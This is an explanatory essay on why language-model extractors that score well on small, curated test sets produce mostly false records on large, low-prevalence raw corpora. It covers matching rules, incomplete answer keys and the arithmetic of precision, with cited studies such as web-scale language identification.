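# Why language models that extract information well on small test sets produce noisy data from large raw corpora

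## From a test score to a claim about a corpus

Information extraction automatically converts free text into structured records, such as names, relations between things, or the filled fields of a form. People can count, sort and join records, which they cannot easily do with prose. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of an analyst who wants to know how airline stocks behave the day after a fare increase. The stock prices are easy to get, but someone has to pull the name of the airline, the details of the increase and the date out of news stories.

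Extraction used to require hand-written rules or a model trained for that single task. A language model needs only a description of the wanted fields. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*. The user writes a schema, which names each field, sets its type (text, whole number, true or false) and explains in plain language what belongs in it. The model receives the schema and a document, and returns one record with the fields filled. Their demonstration uses a recall notice for certain Ford Broncos and a schema with two fields, manufacturer and defect summary. The model put "Ford Motor Company (Ford)" in the first field and a sentence about a rearview camera image that stays on the screen too long in the second. A record can have every field in place, each of the right type, and still be wrong, Megahed and colleagues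 warn, so someone has to compare it with the document.

Nobody can check the records extracted from a million documents by hand. So people usually test the model on a small set, run it on the corpus (the full collection of documents they care about), and assume it will be as accurate there as it was on the test. But the same model can score above 90% on a few hundred prepared passages and then return mostly wrong records from millions of raw documents.

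### Scoring a single passage

People score an extractor against a reference, a human-made answer key for the test set that is also called gold annotation. *Knowledge-based extraction of adverse drug events from biomedical text* (Kang, Singh and colleagues, 2014) describes an extractor that finds pairs of a drug and a side effect. The extractor predates large language models, but the paper prints some of its mistakes next to the answer key, which makes it useful for defining terms. One of the paper's examples reads: "Pneumocystis carinii pneumonia as a complication of methotrexate treatment of asthma". The reference has one pair for this sentence, methotrexate and the pneumonia. The extractor returned that pair and a second one, methotrexate and asthma. The second pair is false because asthma is the disease that the methotrexate was treating.

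Precision is the share of extracted records that are correct, here one of two, or 0.5. Recall is the share of the correct records in the text that the extractor found, here one of one, or 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.67. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two, so an extractor that returns every possible pair gets a poor F1 despite a recall of 1.

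Another of their sentences, "Encephalopathy and seizures induced by intravesical alum irrigations", has two pairs in the reference, and the extractor failed to connect alum with the seizures. If an extractor returns only the encephalopathy pair, its precision on this sentence is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Its F1 is again 0.67, although this output leaves a true side effect out of the database and the earlier output adds a false one. Anyone who plans to use the records as data will want to know which error occurred.

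Neither sentence shows what the extractor does when there is nothing to find. Testing that requires an empty passage, meaning one for which the reference has no pair. "Norethisterone and gestational diabetes" is an empty passage that names a drug and a disease, and the extractor returned a pair from it anyway. The false positive rate is the share of empty passages from which a model extracts something. *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate for a related task, deciding whether a passage from a medical abstract makes a causal claim. Its best classifier, a small language model called PubMedBERT, wrongly found a causal claim in 4.2% of the passages that had none.

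### The running example

A hypothetical extractor of drug and side-effect pairs is tested on 200 passages, half of which contain a pair. Its recall is 0.95 and its false positive rate is 0.02. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that no passage contains more than one pair, that the extractor returns at most one pair per passage, and that whatever it returns from a passage with a pair is correct.

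The extractor returns 95 correct records from the 100 passages with a pair and misses five. It also returns two false records from the 100 empty passages. Its precision is therefore 95/97 = 0.979 and its F1 is 0.964, which would satisfy most people. The owner then runs it on one million passages, where its precision depends on how many contain a pair. A later section calculates that precision.

Researchers do something close to this in practice. Gurulingappa, Mateen‐Rajput and Toldo (2012), in *Extraction of potential adverse drug events from medical case reports*, trained an extractor for the same kind of pair and measured an F1 of 0.87 on 210 test documents. They then ran it on every article published before 2009 in MEDLINE, the large database of medical literature, and extracted 165,680 relations between 1,611 drugs and 5,079 side effects. To validate the result, they picked three drugs,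 took the extracted side effects that were missing from a database of drug leaflets, and compared them with label changes that the British regulator proposed in 2009. They list three matches, one for each drug.

That is a good find for drug safety, since the extractor picked up from the literature what the leaflets did not yet mention. But three confirmed pairs are not enough to estimate precision, because the 165,680 relations could still be mostly right or mostly wrong. Researchers still work in this order with language models. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) compares 17 models with records that people had extracted by hand, then uses GPT-4o, one of the leading models, for the large-scale extraction.

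### How a test set comes about

Builders of test sets start by looking for documents that are worth annotating. The builders of the ADE (adverse drug event) corpus searched a medical database for case reports with the subject headings "drug therapy" and "adverse effect". According to Kang and colleagues, they made public only the sentences that contain at least one pair of a drug and an adverse effect, 4,272 sentences from 1,644 abstracts. The same abstracts contain another 7,560 sentences without a pair, which Kang and colleagues put back for their own evaluation. The corpus is still in use, and *Logic Sketch Prompting (LSP)* (2025) reports the scores of three language models on its second version.

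Test sets of hospital records are filtered in a similar way. The standard n2c2 test set has 505 discharge summaries. Zitu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizability of machine learning methods in detecting adverse drug events*, explain that its builders searched the descriptions of diagnosis codes for side effects and then screened the hits by hand. This selection produces a high prevalence, the share of passages (or here, notes) that contain the target. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models*, report a prevalence of 76.7% in the n2c2 test notes and 8.3% in a second set, which they annotated themselves from another hospital's records. Even the second set was selected, because every note in it mentions at least one of two chosen antidepressants.

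The builders of a test set determine its prevalence, knowingly or not. *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark for searching large collections, describes how its builders did this. For the drug-safety questions, they kept all 1,559 articles that match at least one of five reactions, then added a random sample of other articles until about 5% of the collection matched each reaction. Adding more articles could have lowered that share to 1%, and adding fewer could have left it at 20%.

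Kunle-John and colleagues retrieved 24,603 abstracts with the keyword "causality" and cut them into passages of two to five sentences. To make the text easier to read and annotate, they removed every passage containing a number or an unusual character. This is a drastic step in medical writing, and they acknowledge that it may exclude causal claims that involve doses, measurements, trial outcomes or gene symbols. They annotated 30,000 of the remaining passages and found a causal claim in 3,945. Their extraction test uses only those 3,945, so every passage in it has something to extract.

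In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) worked in the opposite direction. They had GPT-4o invent a complete record and then write an email around it. They reviewed the emails by hand and corrected or discarded any that disagreed with their records. All 995 emails in the finished benchmark contain a value for every field in the schema.

The last step is annotation, which follows written rules that can be long. In *FNLP Lecture 4*, Titov mentions guidelines of more than 300 pages for marking the grammatical structure of English sentences. Usually two people annotate the same text independently and then settle their differences. In *Development of a benchmark corpus*, Gurulingappa, Rajput and colleagues (2012) did this in several rounds for the ADE corpus and merged the results into a consensus. Wu and colleagues drafted rules, tried them on a few notes, debated the results,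 and revised the rules before annotating again. Their annotators then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 on 300 notes. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when two people agree on everything.

Selecting documents this way is reasonable, because annotators are expensive and their time is wasted on documents without the thing under study. Kunle-John and colleagues give this reason for using their keyword. The selection does harm only when someone assumes the score also holds for documents that did not go through it.

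### The argument and its five premises

The reasoning behind most large extraction runs is short: it scored 95% on the test, so 95% of the output is right. There is already a slip in the wording. The 95% may be recall or F1, whereas the share of the output that is right is precision. In the running example recall is 0.95 and precision 0.979. But suppose that the owner is careful and quotes the precision. To carry it over to the corpus, the argument still needs all of the following:

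1. A record that is correct according to the reference is also correct for the user.
2. The corpus has the same prevalence as the test set.
3. The text of the corpus is of the same kind as the text of the test set.
4. When there is nothing to extract, the model returns nothing, at least as reliably as it did in the test.
5. The test set is large enough to show the errors that matter.

If all five hold, the precision on the corpus should be near 0.979. Any one of them can fail while the other four hold, and the conclusion is then unsupported.

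Even if the million passages resembled the test passages in every respect, the extracted records could still be useless, because the rules used to annotate the reference embody decisions that the user would have made differently. Wu and colleagues count it as a side effect when a doctor notes that the dose may have to change if a symptom gets worse. A user who wants only events that happened would reject that record. In an odder example from Kunle-John and colleagues, a passage describes an examination of the fallopian tubes as well tolerated and recommends it as a first-line procedure. The reference lists the recommendation as an effect of the tolerability, which counts as a causal relation under their rules, but someone compiling a list of what causes what in medicine would probably delete it.

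Prevalence can change even when the wording of the documents doesn't. A hospital might test its extractor on notes about patients with a suspected drug reaction, then run it on all its notes, which the same doctors wrote in the same style. Recall and the false positive rate may well stay the same, because recall is measured only on passages that contain a pair and the false positive rate only on passages that don't. Precision can still change, because it depends on the proportion of each kind of passage.

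A change in the kind of text is called distribution shift. Half of the million passages might contain a pair, just as in the test, but they might be patients' posts, while the test used sentences from journals. In *Evaluating knowledge fusion models on detecting adverse drug events in text*, Wegner, Fröhlich and Madan (2025) tested one model design on several kinds of text about side effects. Its F1 was 65% on tweets and 94% on drug labels. The data sets differ in more than style, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the language of Twitter, but the score on labels would have been a poor predictor of the score on tweets.

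It is easy to overestimate how well the model avoids false positives on empty passages, because some of them are much harder than others. If the 100 empty passages of the running example never mention a drug, a false positive rate of 0.02 is easy to achieve. The empty passages of the corpus may often mention drugs next to the diseases that they treat, as with methotrexate and asthma. Kang and colleagues examined 100 random errors of their extractor. In 64 of them, it had recognised the drug and the condition correctly but wrongly linked them, and 46 of those 64 errors were in sentences without any true pair. A benchmark in which every message is complete, like that of Tenckhoff and colleagues, gives no evidence about how a model handles empty passages. This premise also bears on the one about prevalence, because the number of empty passages affects precision at a false positive rate of 0.02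 but would not at a rate of exactly zero, when they would add no false records.

Finally, a small test gives an imprecise error rate. The false positive rate in the running example rests on two passages. It would be 0.01 with one fewer false record and 0.04 with two more, and nobody could tell from the 200 passages which figure is closest to the truth. Counting fields or annotations makes a test look bigger than it is. *RegExtract* (2026), a benchmark for extracting chemical regulations, has 976 annotations, but they come from 20 documents. Megahed and colleagues had reviewers rate 720 extracted fields from 30 recall notices and found 98.6% fully correct. A model that fails only on one unusual kind of notice could still get perfect ratings if none of the 30 is of that kind.

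## What scoring against an answer key measures and misses

The first premise was that a record that is correct according to the reference is also correct for the user. To test this, researchers have to decide when the model's answer and the reference are the same, and they do so in different ways. For example, if the reference gives "Fiji" for one field of a shop listing for bottled water and the model returns "Fiji Natural Artesian Water", they have to decide whether the two match.

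### When two answers count as the same

Exact matching compares the two strings after light cleaning, such as converting capitals to lower case. Here it marks the model wrong. Fuzzy matching accepts any pair of strings whose similarity is above a threshold. A common version slides the shorter string along the longer one to find the position where it matches with the fewest single-character edits. "Fiji" needs no edits, so the similarity is 100 out of 100 and the answer passes. In semantic matching, a person or an LLM judge (a language model used to grade another model's output) decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

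Most judges would probably accept the longer answer, but whether they should depends on how the field will be used. If the field holds the brand and the user wants to count products per brand, the longer answer will make one brand appear as two in the table, so exact match is the better scoring method for that user.

*Beyond Exact Match* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) measures how much the matching rule affects scores. It tests two inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 200 products from MAVE, a public benchmark of 2.2 million product listings. Each model extracted the brand, colour, size and material of every product under four different prompts, which gave 6,400 answers in total. Changing from exact to fuzzy matching raised GPT-4o-mini's average F1 from 0.496 to 0.617, a gain of 0.121 on the same answers. The choice of model made less difference, since the two models were 0.017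 apart under exact matching and 0.005 apart under fuzzy matching. A published F1 of 0.62 is therefore not evidence of a better model than a published 0.50 unless both papers used the same matching rule.

Dwivedi and Soni also conclude that MAVE's answer key has a noise rate of 23.2%, because 737 of the 3,172 answers that failed the exact match passed the fuzzy match. They treat all 737 as semantically correct, but fuzzy matching only compares characters. By the paper's formula, "L" against "XL" scores 100 and "10.9 oz" against "16.9 oz" scores 86, so both wrong answers pass the threshold of 80. Many of the answers that correctly pass don't reveal noise in the key either. One of the listed examples is "Queen size" where the key has "Queen", which is also correct.

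They offer two checks in support. In the first, they inspected 50 "representative" cases and found all 50 correct. This would be decent evidence if they had drawn the 50 at random from the 737, but they don't say they did. The cases also overlap, because the 6,400 answers concern only 800 fields, each answered eight times.

The second check is a Cohen's kappa of 0.769 between the two matching rules, which they interpret as a sign that fuzzy matching isn't adding random errors. Kappa can't show this, because fuzzy matching accepts everything that exact matching accepts, so kappa depends here only on how many answers each rule accepts. A rule that accepted the exact matches plus 737 randomly chosen failures would also have a kappa of 0.769. The experiment shows that the matching rule can change F1 by 0.12, but not how much of that change comes from answers that are actually correct.

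Looser scoring rules can give credit for wrong answers. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, Jourlin (2026) extracted relations from Wikipedia articles and scored them with a hand-made dictionary of synonyms. The dictionary groups "spouse", "mother" and "father" together, so a model that labels someone's mother as their spouse gets full credit. F1 rose from 0.26 in the first version of the system to 0.70 in the version that introduced both this dictionary and a new prompt. Jourlin attributes the gain to the prompt design, although the scoring became more generous at the same time.

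A milder case comes from *From archive to resource* (2026), which describes the extraction of data from old study reports. An LLM judge sorted the extracted values into correct, partially correct and incorrect, and the evaluation counted the partially correct ones as correct. For example, "Oral" was partially correct where the answer key had "Oral Gavage", which means dosing through a tube into the stomach. "Oral" is enough to find all the studies with oral dosing, but not to compare gavage with medicated feed.

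*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on 52 scientific papers and scored their output at three levels of leniency. The strict level accepts only answers equivalent to the key. The medium level also accepts answers with more detail than the key, such as "children aged 5–18 years" for "children". The lenient level also accepts answers with less detail. For records that combine a study's population with its sample size or location, average F1 was 20.7% at the strict level, 42.7% at the medium level and 71.3% at the lenient level, so the same output could be described as a failure or as fairly good depending on the level used.

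For records about variables, units and statistical methods, F1 rose only from 35.8% to 47.2%, so most of those errors were real and not differences in wording. The models also had to answer questions about the whole set of papers, such as how many countries the studies covered. Only exact answers counted, and the models got 39.0% of the questions about study descriptions right and 2.3% of those about variables and methods. They couldn't run code, so they may sometimes have miscounted. Still, people extract records to count and compare them, and a lenient F1 of 71.3% gives little assurance that the counts will be right.

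Semantic matching also adds the LLM judge's mistakes. Tan and colleagues had two people label 100 pairs of answers, and where the two agreed, the judge gave the same label in 85% of cases. They had balanced the sample across the possible labels, so the judge's error rate over all its decisions could be higher or lower than 15%.

### Correct records that the key lacks

A perfect matching rule doesn't help when the correct answer is missing from the answer key. The best-known case is DocRED, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages in which the task is to find relations between the people, places and things in a passage. *Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains why its key has gaps. An average passage has about 390 pairs of entities and there are 96 types of relation, which gives some 38,000 possible records, too many for anyone to consider. The builders therefore showed annotators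 about 28 suggestions per passage, taken from the database Wikidata and an older extraction model, and the annotators kept 12.5 on average. Relations that neither source had suggested never entered the key. For example, one passage says that Max Martin and Shellback produced the song "I Knew You Were Trouble", but the key lists only Max Martin, so an extractor that returned both would have got a false positive for Shellback.

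Tan, Xu and colleagues used three newer models to suggest more candidate relations, had people check them, and published the result as Re-DocRED. The number of relations in the same 4,053 passages rose from 50,503 to 120,664. More than half of the relations now in the key had previously counted as errors when a model found them. The extraction models of the time scored about 13 F1 points higher when trained and tested on the new version.

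They also tested another benchmark, made of single sentences. When they deleted 30% of its relations from both the training and the test data, F1 fell from 90.9% to 68.5%. They then repeated the test using only pairs that had a relation, so the model only had to name the type, and the deletions lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Gaps in a key therefore mainly affect results on deciding whether there is anything to extract, which is also the decision that matters most on a large corpus.

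An incomplete answer key can make some extractors look better than they are, even as it makes others look worse. A model that misses most relations gets a higher recall score when the key omits them too. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (Sun, 2026) scored the same GPT-5.2 outputs on 998 DocRED passages against an old key and a fuller one. With a plain prompt, F1 was 0.298 on the old key and 0.286 on the fuller one.

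The ranking of the methods also changed. Under the old key, the best of eight methods was Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own output, with an F1 of 0.329. A method that points out logical gaps to the model (if A is married to B, then B is married to A) came fifth with 0.294. Under the new key they swapped places, with 0.272 for Self-Refine and 0.296 for the other method. Choosing a method by its DocRED score would have meant choosing Self-Refine, which deletes records as it revises. Of the deleted records, 31% were true according to the new key, compared with 14% according to the old one.

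Sun found the same problem in training. Rewarding a smaller model for its score on DocRED raised its F1 by 0.025 on the old answer key, but the gain disappeared on the new one. About a fifth of the records the model had stopped producing were true relations missing from the old key.

### Checking the supposed errors by hand

One remedy is to have people read the records that the key marks as wrong. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023), in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, did this for GPT-3, now a very old model. On the ADE corpus of drugs and side effects, one of their test sets, annotators judged that 51.67% of the apparent false positives were correct and that 32.61% of the apparent misses were not misses. In one sentence, a patient became severely short of breath four days after an injection of goserelin acetate, which the doctors considered a flare-up.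 The reference pairs the drug with "flare". GPT-3 paired it with "severe dyspnea" (severe breathlessness), which is arguably more useful but was scored as a false positive.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) reports a similar result for the related task of finding limitations that a scientific paper does not admit to. It examines 100 outputs that an LLM judge had failed to match to the reference and concludes that 67 were not strictly errors. Of those 67, 40 were just more specific than the reference.

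These re-checks are good evidence that exact matching rejects many correct records, but the corrected scores are less convincing because the re-checks are one-sided. Wadhwa and colleagues sent only the apparent errors to the annotators. A record that matched a mistake in the reference still counted as correct, so the re-check could raise the score but never lower it. They also compared GPT-3's corrected scores with published scores of older models whose supposed errors nobody had re-read. In *Tree-of-Concerns*, the people who judged the outputs valid had built the system that produced them.

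In the running example, suppose the annotators overlooked a pair in five of the 100 passages they marked as empty, and the extractor finds all five. It still returns its two false records, so it appears to have extracted something from seven empty passages. The five oversights raise its measured false positive rate to 0.07, more than three times the true rate of 2/95, or 0.021. They also lower its measured precision from 100/102 = 0.980 to 95/102 = 0.931.

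### Keys with wrong answers

Reference answers can also be plainly wrong. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) checked several public benchmarks with error-detection software from their company, Cleanlab. They say that every benchmark they examined, including ones for financial news, lease contracts and personal data, was full of wrong or inconsistent answers. Cleanlab sells this software, and the article gives examples but no error rates, so it is better evidence that such errors exist than that they are everywhere.

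*VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for filling in schemas from documents, provides independent evidence of errors in answer keys. On 91 of its documents, about 5% of the total, none of the 18 models that read page images got a perfect score, and the paper attributes this mostly to leftover annotation errors. Such errors lower every model's score by about the same amount, so they may not affect the ranking, but they do reduce the score a perfect model could reach.

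A wrong key can also lead to credit for wrong answers, especially when models helped to write it. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 370 business documents. For most of the real documents, Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems and accepted a value into the key when all of them agreed. People checked the disputed values against the page. This is a sensible way to save labour, and they chose systems from different families because similar ones share mistakes. But if all the systems misread a value in the same way, the mistake enters the key, and a tested model that repeats it gets credit. Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose own product ranks first in the benchmark.

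### Outputs that drop out of the score

Models sometimes return broken or incomplete output that a program can't score, and the evaluator then has to decide what to do with it.

In *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER*, Ye and Mitchell (2026) tested how well models mark diseases, chemicals and other terms in medical texts. They excluded unusable outputs from the F1 but reported how many there were. For Llama-3.1, a small model from 2024, they excluded 29.3% of the abstracts in NCBI-Disease, a standard test set, when the prompt contained ten examples. For Gemma-3 on a harder set with 21 types of term, the share was 47.9%. GPT-4o had almost no invalid outputs, so the problem mainly affects smaller models, which are the ones people can afford to run on millions of documents.

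On NCBI-Disease, Llama-3.1 had an F1 of 0.554 with five examples in the prompt and 0.551 with ten, but the share of invalid outputs rose from 10.3% to 29.3%. The two prompts look about equally good by F1 alone because F1 was calculated without the abstracts that had invalid outputs. If those abstracts are counted as empty outputs, and contain about as many disease names as the others, F1 is roughly 0.52 with five examples and 0.44 with ten.

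In *DocIE@XLLM25*, Popovič, Kangen and colleagues (2025) tested their model on Re-DocRED, where only 38.8% of its outputs were usable. For identifying the entities in a passage, F1 was 61.06% on the passages with usable output and 33.72% on all passages. Precision was 58.61% in both cases, because an output that a program can't read adds no records and therefore no false ones.

A model can score perfect precision even when most of its outputs are unusable. In a comparison of six models with a minimal prompt, Jourlin reports a precision of 1.000 for Gemma-4, but the evaluation program could not read 98.0% of its outputs, so that score is based on about ten of the 500 samples. Jourlin counted the unreadable outputs as failures, so the problem is obvious from the recall of 0.020 and F1 of 0.039. A paper that reported only precision, or that dropped the unreadable samples before computing recall,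 would have made Gemma-4 look like the best of the six models.

Evaluators can easily avoid the problem by counting unusable output as a failure. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026), a test on records of courses and grades, replaces every unusable output with an empty table. Zhang and colleagues give a zero to any document that a system rejects or fails to return.

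### Blank fields

Evaluators also disagree about fields that are rightly blank. Consider a form with ten fields, of which four have a value and six are blank. A model gets two of the four values right, gets one wrong and misses the last. It leaves five of the blank fields blank and invents a value for the sixth. The scores depend on the rule:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of a model that leaves every field blank |
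|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct blank counts as a correct answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Correct blanks don't count; a wrong value is also a miss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correct blanks don't count; a wrong value is not a miss | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues use the first rule for single fields because they want to reward a model for leaving a blank field empty. Under this rule, an invented value lowers both precision and recall. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that a model can score well on mostly blank forms without finding any values.

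The second rule follows the usual definition of recall. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) also leaves correct blanks out of its scores, on the grounds that matching blanks are not useful evidence of correct extraction. That is reasonable for a database of measurements, but someone about to process a million mostly empty documents most needs to know how often the model correctly leaves a field blank, and the scores omit this unless they report the false positive rate separately.

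The third rule, used in *From archive to resource*, counts a miss only when the model returns no value. A model that always guesses therefore has no misses, and its recall is 1 if at least one guess is right.

Papers don't always make clear which rule they used. Dwivedi and Soni define precision over the answers that are not blank, yet their average F1 under exact matching, about 0.504, equals the share of correct answers, 3,228 of 6,400. This suggests that they counted correct blanks. The other *ExtractBench* (February 2026), an unrelated benchmark, separates fields that the model explicitly left empty from fields missing from its output.

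Credit for fields correctly left blank may also explain some very high scores per field. On their corrected benchmark for personal data, Goh and Mueller found that GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right, but got every field right in only 46% of the texts. The schema has 56 categories of personal data, most of which a given text is unlikely to mention. The 46% figure is more relevant to a company that wants to remove all personal data from its files.

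The precision of 0.979 in the running example could thus be too low, because the key lacks some correct records, or too high, because the matching rule accepted wrong ones. The owner can check this and get a trustworthy precision for the 200 test passages by reading the matched and unmatched records and choosing a matching rule that suits the intended use. This method cannot give a precision for the million other passages, because nobody has written an answer key for them.

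## Why precision falls when most documents are irrelevant

In the running example, we can calculate the expected precision on the million passages without an answer key if we know the prevalence and if recall and the false positive rate stay the same as in the test.

Call the prevalence p, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N passages, pN contain a pair, and the extractor returns prN correct records from them. The other (1 − p)N passages are empty, and it returns (1 − p)fN false records from those. N cancels when we divide the correct records by all the records:

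precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

In the test, p was 0.5, r was 0.95 and f was 0.02, so precision was 0.979, as before. If only 0.5% of the million passages contain a pair, and r and f stay the same, the extractor finds 4,750 of the 5,000 pairs. It also returns 19,900 false records from the 995,000 empty passages, so its precision falls to 4,750/24,650, or 19%.

| Prevalence | Correct records per million passages | False records per million passages | Precision |
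|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 10,000 | 97.9% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84.1% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 19,000 | 71.4% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32.4% |
| 0.5% | 4,750 | 19,900 | 19.3% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |

As prevalence falls below 10%, the number of correct records keeps shrinking while the number of false records hardly changes, because nearly all the passages are already empty. Better recall wouldn't help much, since precision at a prevalence of 0.5% would be only 20% even with perfect recall. To reach 95% precision, the extractor would need a false positive rate of about 0.00025, 80 times lower than the rate measured in the test.

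A prevalence of 1% or less is not unusual. In *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, Polak and Morgan (2023) extracted physical properties of materials and found only about one relevant sentence per 100 irrelevant ones, even in papers selected by a keyword search. *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* (2021) describes a test of relation extraction in which 97.5% of the cases contain none of the target relations, compared with 50% in an existing benchmark. The best models of the time dropped from an F1 of around 80 to around 30. The new test also used different data, so prevalence may not account for the whole drop.

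Prevalence also affects which extractor is better, so the one with the higher F1 on the test set can be the wrong choice for the corpus. Suppose a more cautious extractor has a recall of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.002. At a prevalence of 50%, its F1 is 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the first extractor. At 0.5%, it returns 3,750 correct and 1,990 false records, a precision of 65%, and its F1 is 0.70, compared with 0.32 for the first.

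Ranking tools by precision gives the same order at any prevalence, because the order depends only on each tool's ratio of r to f. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes this point about tools that look for made-up citations in scientific papers. The precision itself can still be very low. If 2% of citations are made up, 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

### What 100 empty passages can establish

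If the owner had seen no false positives in the 100 empty test passages, the measured precision would have been perfect, but the true false positive rate could still have been above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent empty passages is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately 3/n, the 95% upper limit on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is standard in drug safety, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains: if none of the n patients in a trial had a certain side effect, the risk of it could still be as high as 3/n.

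With 100 empty passages the limit is 3%. At that rate, precision on the corpus would be 14%, so a model with a perfect score on this test could still produce a database in which six out of seven records are false. The two false positives the owner saw aren't much more informative. The usual 95% interval for two in 100 runs from 0.24% to 7.0%, so precision on the corpus could be anywhere from about 6% to 66%.

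Certifying a false-positive rate of 0.00025 takes about 12,000 empty passages with no false positives. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives 2,995 clean cases as the corresponding figure for a rate of 0.001. Even 12,000 passages will rarely be enough in practice, because an extractor whose true rate is exactly 0.00025 makes three mistakes in that many passages on average and would make none only one time in 20. The passages also have to be a random sample of the empty passages in the corpus, since an extractor could handle thousands of easy ones correctly and still fail on hard ones.

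### Looking for rare languages on the web

The classic example comes from language identification, the task of deciding which language a text is in. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) wanted to collect text in hundreds of less common languages from the web. This meant, for example, extracting every Aymara sentence from a corpus that contains hardly any. Their classifier for 224 languages had a median F1 of 96.8% on held-out test sets. They ran it on about 100 billion web documents, then had people who knew the languages, or closely related ones, check samples of the result. For many of the rarer languages, only around 5% of the sentences were in the right language, and for Zhuang only 1% were.

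A classifier with a low false positive rate can still return mostly irrelevant pages when relevant ones are rare. Suppose that 10,000 of the web's 100 billion pages are in some language, and that a classifier finds 99% of them with a false positive rate of 0.01%. It returns 9,900 correct pages and about 10 million wrong ones, so about 0.1% of the pages it returns are in the right language.

The wrong sentences in each language's collection tended to be of one kind, which the classifier confused with that language. About 91% of the supposed Varhadi came from garbled PDF files, and 93% of the supposed Dimli contained web page code. The Ilocano collection had a lot of garbled JavaScript. Most of the "Chechen" was Russian written with a space between every two letters. Half of the Oromo collection was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the classifier used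 short sequences of letters and "essa" is very common in Oromo. The text labelled Uyghur was mostly Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, which the classifier had never learned to recognise. Even Cherokee, which has its own script, was confused with English, because people on the internet use Cherokee letters to decorate English text.

Prevalence therefore explains only part of the gap between 96.8% and 5%. A clean test set contains no broken PDFs, so the third premise, about the kind of text, also failed. The two failures compound each other, because a mistake on an unusual kind of text adds little noise until the corpus contains a billion examples of that text.

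Caswell and colleagues tried three ways of filtering the collections. The first drops a sentence if fewer than 20% of its words are on a list of known words in the language. The second keeps a sentence only if it contains a word distinctive of the language, such as "wetin" for Nigerian Pidgin. The third uses a larger neural network that was also trained on the noisy web text. The table gives the percentage of sentences in the right language.

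| Language | Unfiltered | Known words | Distinctive word | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 33.0 |
| Cherokee | 16.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 47.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 83.0 |
| Swiss German | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Median | 5.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 71.2 |

Word lists remove gibberish and essay advertisements, but they are useless for a language that shares most of its words with a much more common relative, as Swiss German does with German. No filter worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole, where precision stayed at 0%. Still, the filters made it possible to collect at least 100,000 fairly clean sentences in each of more than 500 languages, far more than earlier collections had for the rarer languages.

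Newer models still have this problem. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label web text in 109 languages and tested eight classifiers on it. GlotLID, which scored best on clean, professionally translated text, had an F1 of 96.5% there and 68.6% on the web text. The paper also reports false positive rates, as Caswell and colleagues had urged. On a combined test of 1,351 languages, GlotLID's average rate was 0.01%, the same as in the calculation above. GPT-5, a general language model from 2025, had a rate of 0.05%, which on 100 billion pages would mean 50 million pages wrongly assigned to an average language.

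### One detector, three collections

In Caswell and colleagues' crawl, the kind of text and the prevalence changed together. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) comes closer to isolating prevalence, although its detector works on prices, not text. The detector scans the price of a stock market future for sudden moves to find when the US government or the Federal Reserve announced economic news. Official calendars list the real announcements, so every detection can be checked. Huang and colleagues call a detection with no matching announcement a phantom.

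Across three sets of candidate times, the same detector produced a larger share of phantom detections when fewer of the times had an announcement. In the Federal Reserve's own meeting calendar, every time had an announcement, and 0% of the detections were phantoms. On the first Friday of each month, 82% of the times had one, and 9.0% of the detections were phantoms. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, only 10.5% of the times had one, and 81.7% of the detections were phantoms.

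Averaging the detector's results on the first two sets would have led one to expect a precision of 0.955 on the third, but the measured precision was 0.183. The formula gives 0.177, using the third set's prevalence and recall and a false positive rate derived from the detector's rule.

That false positive rate was very high because a mistake in the detector's formula made it react to about one ordinary moment in three. Nobody could have noticed this on the first set, which had no negatives and so no possible false positives. The counts for the other two sets imply rates of about 0.31 and 0.35, so the detector was about equally bad on both, even though it looked good on one of them. This is a single detector on a single price series, and the size of the effect will differ elsewhere, but it is rare to have an independent list that makes it possible to identify every false record.

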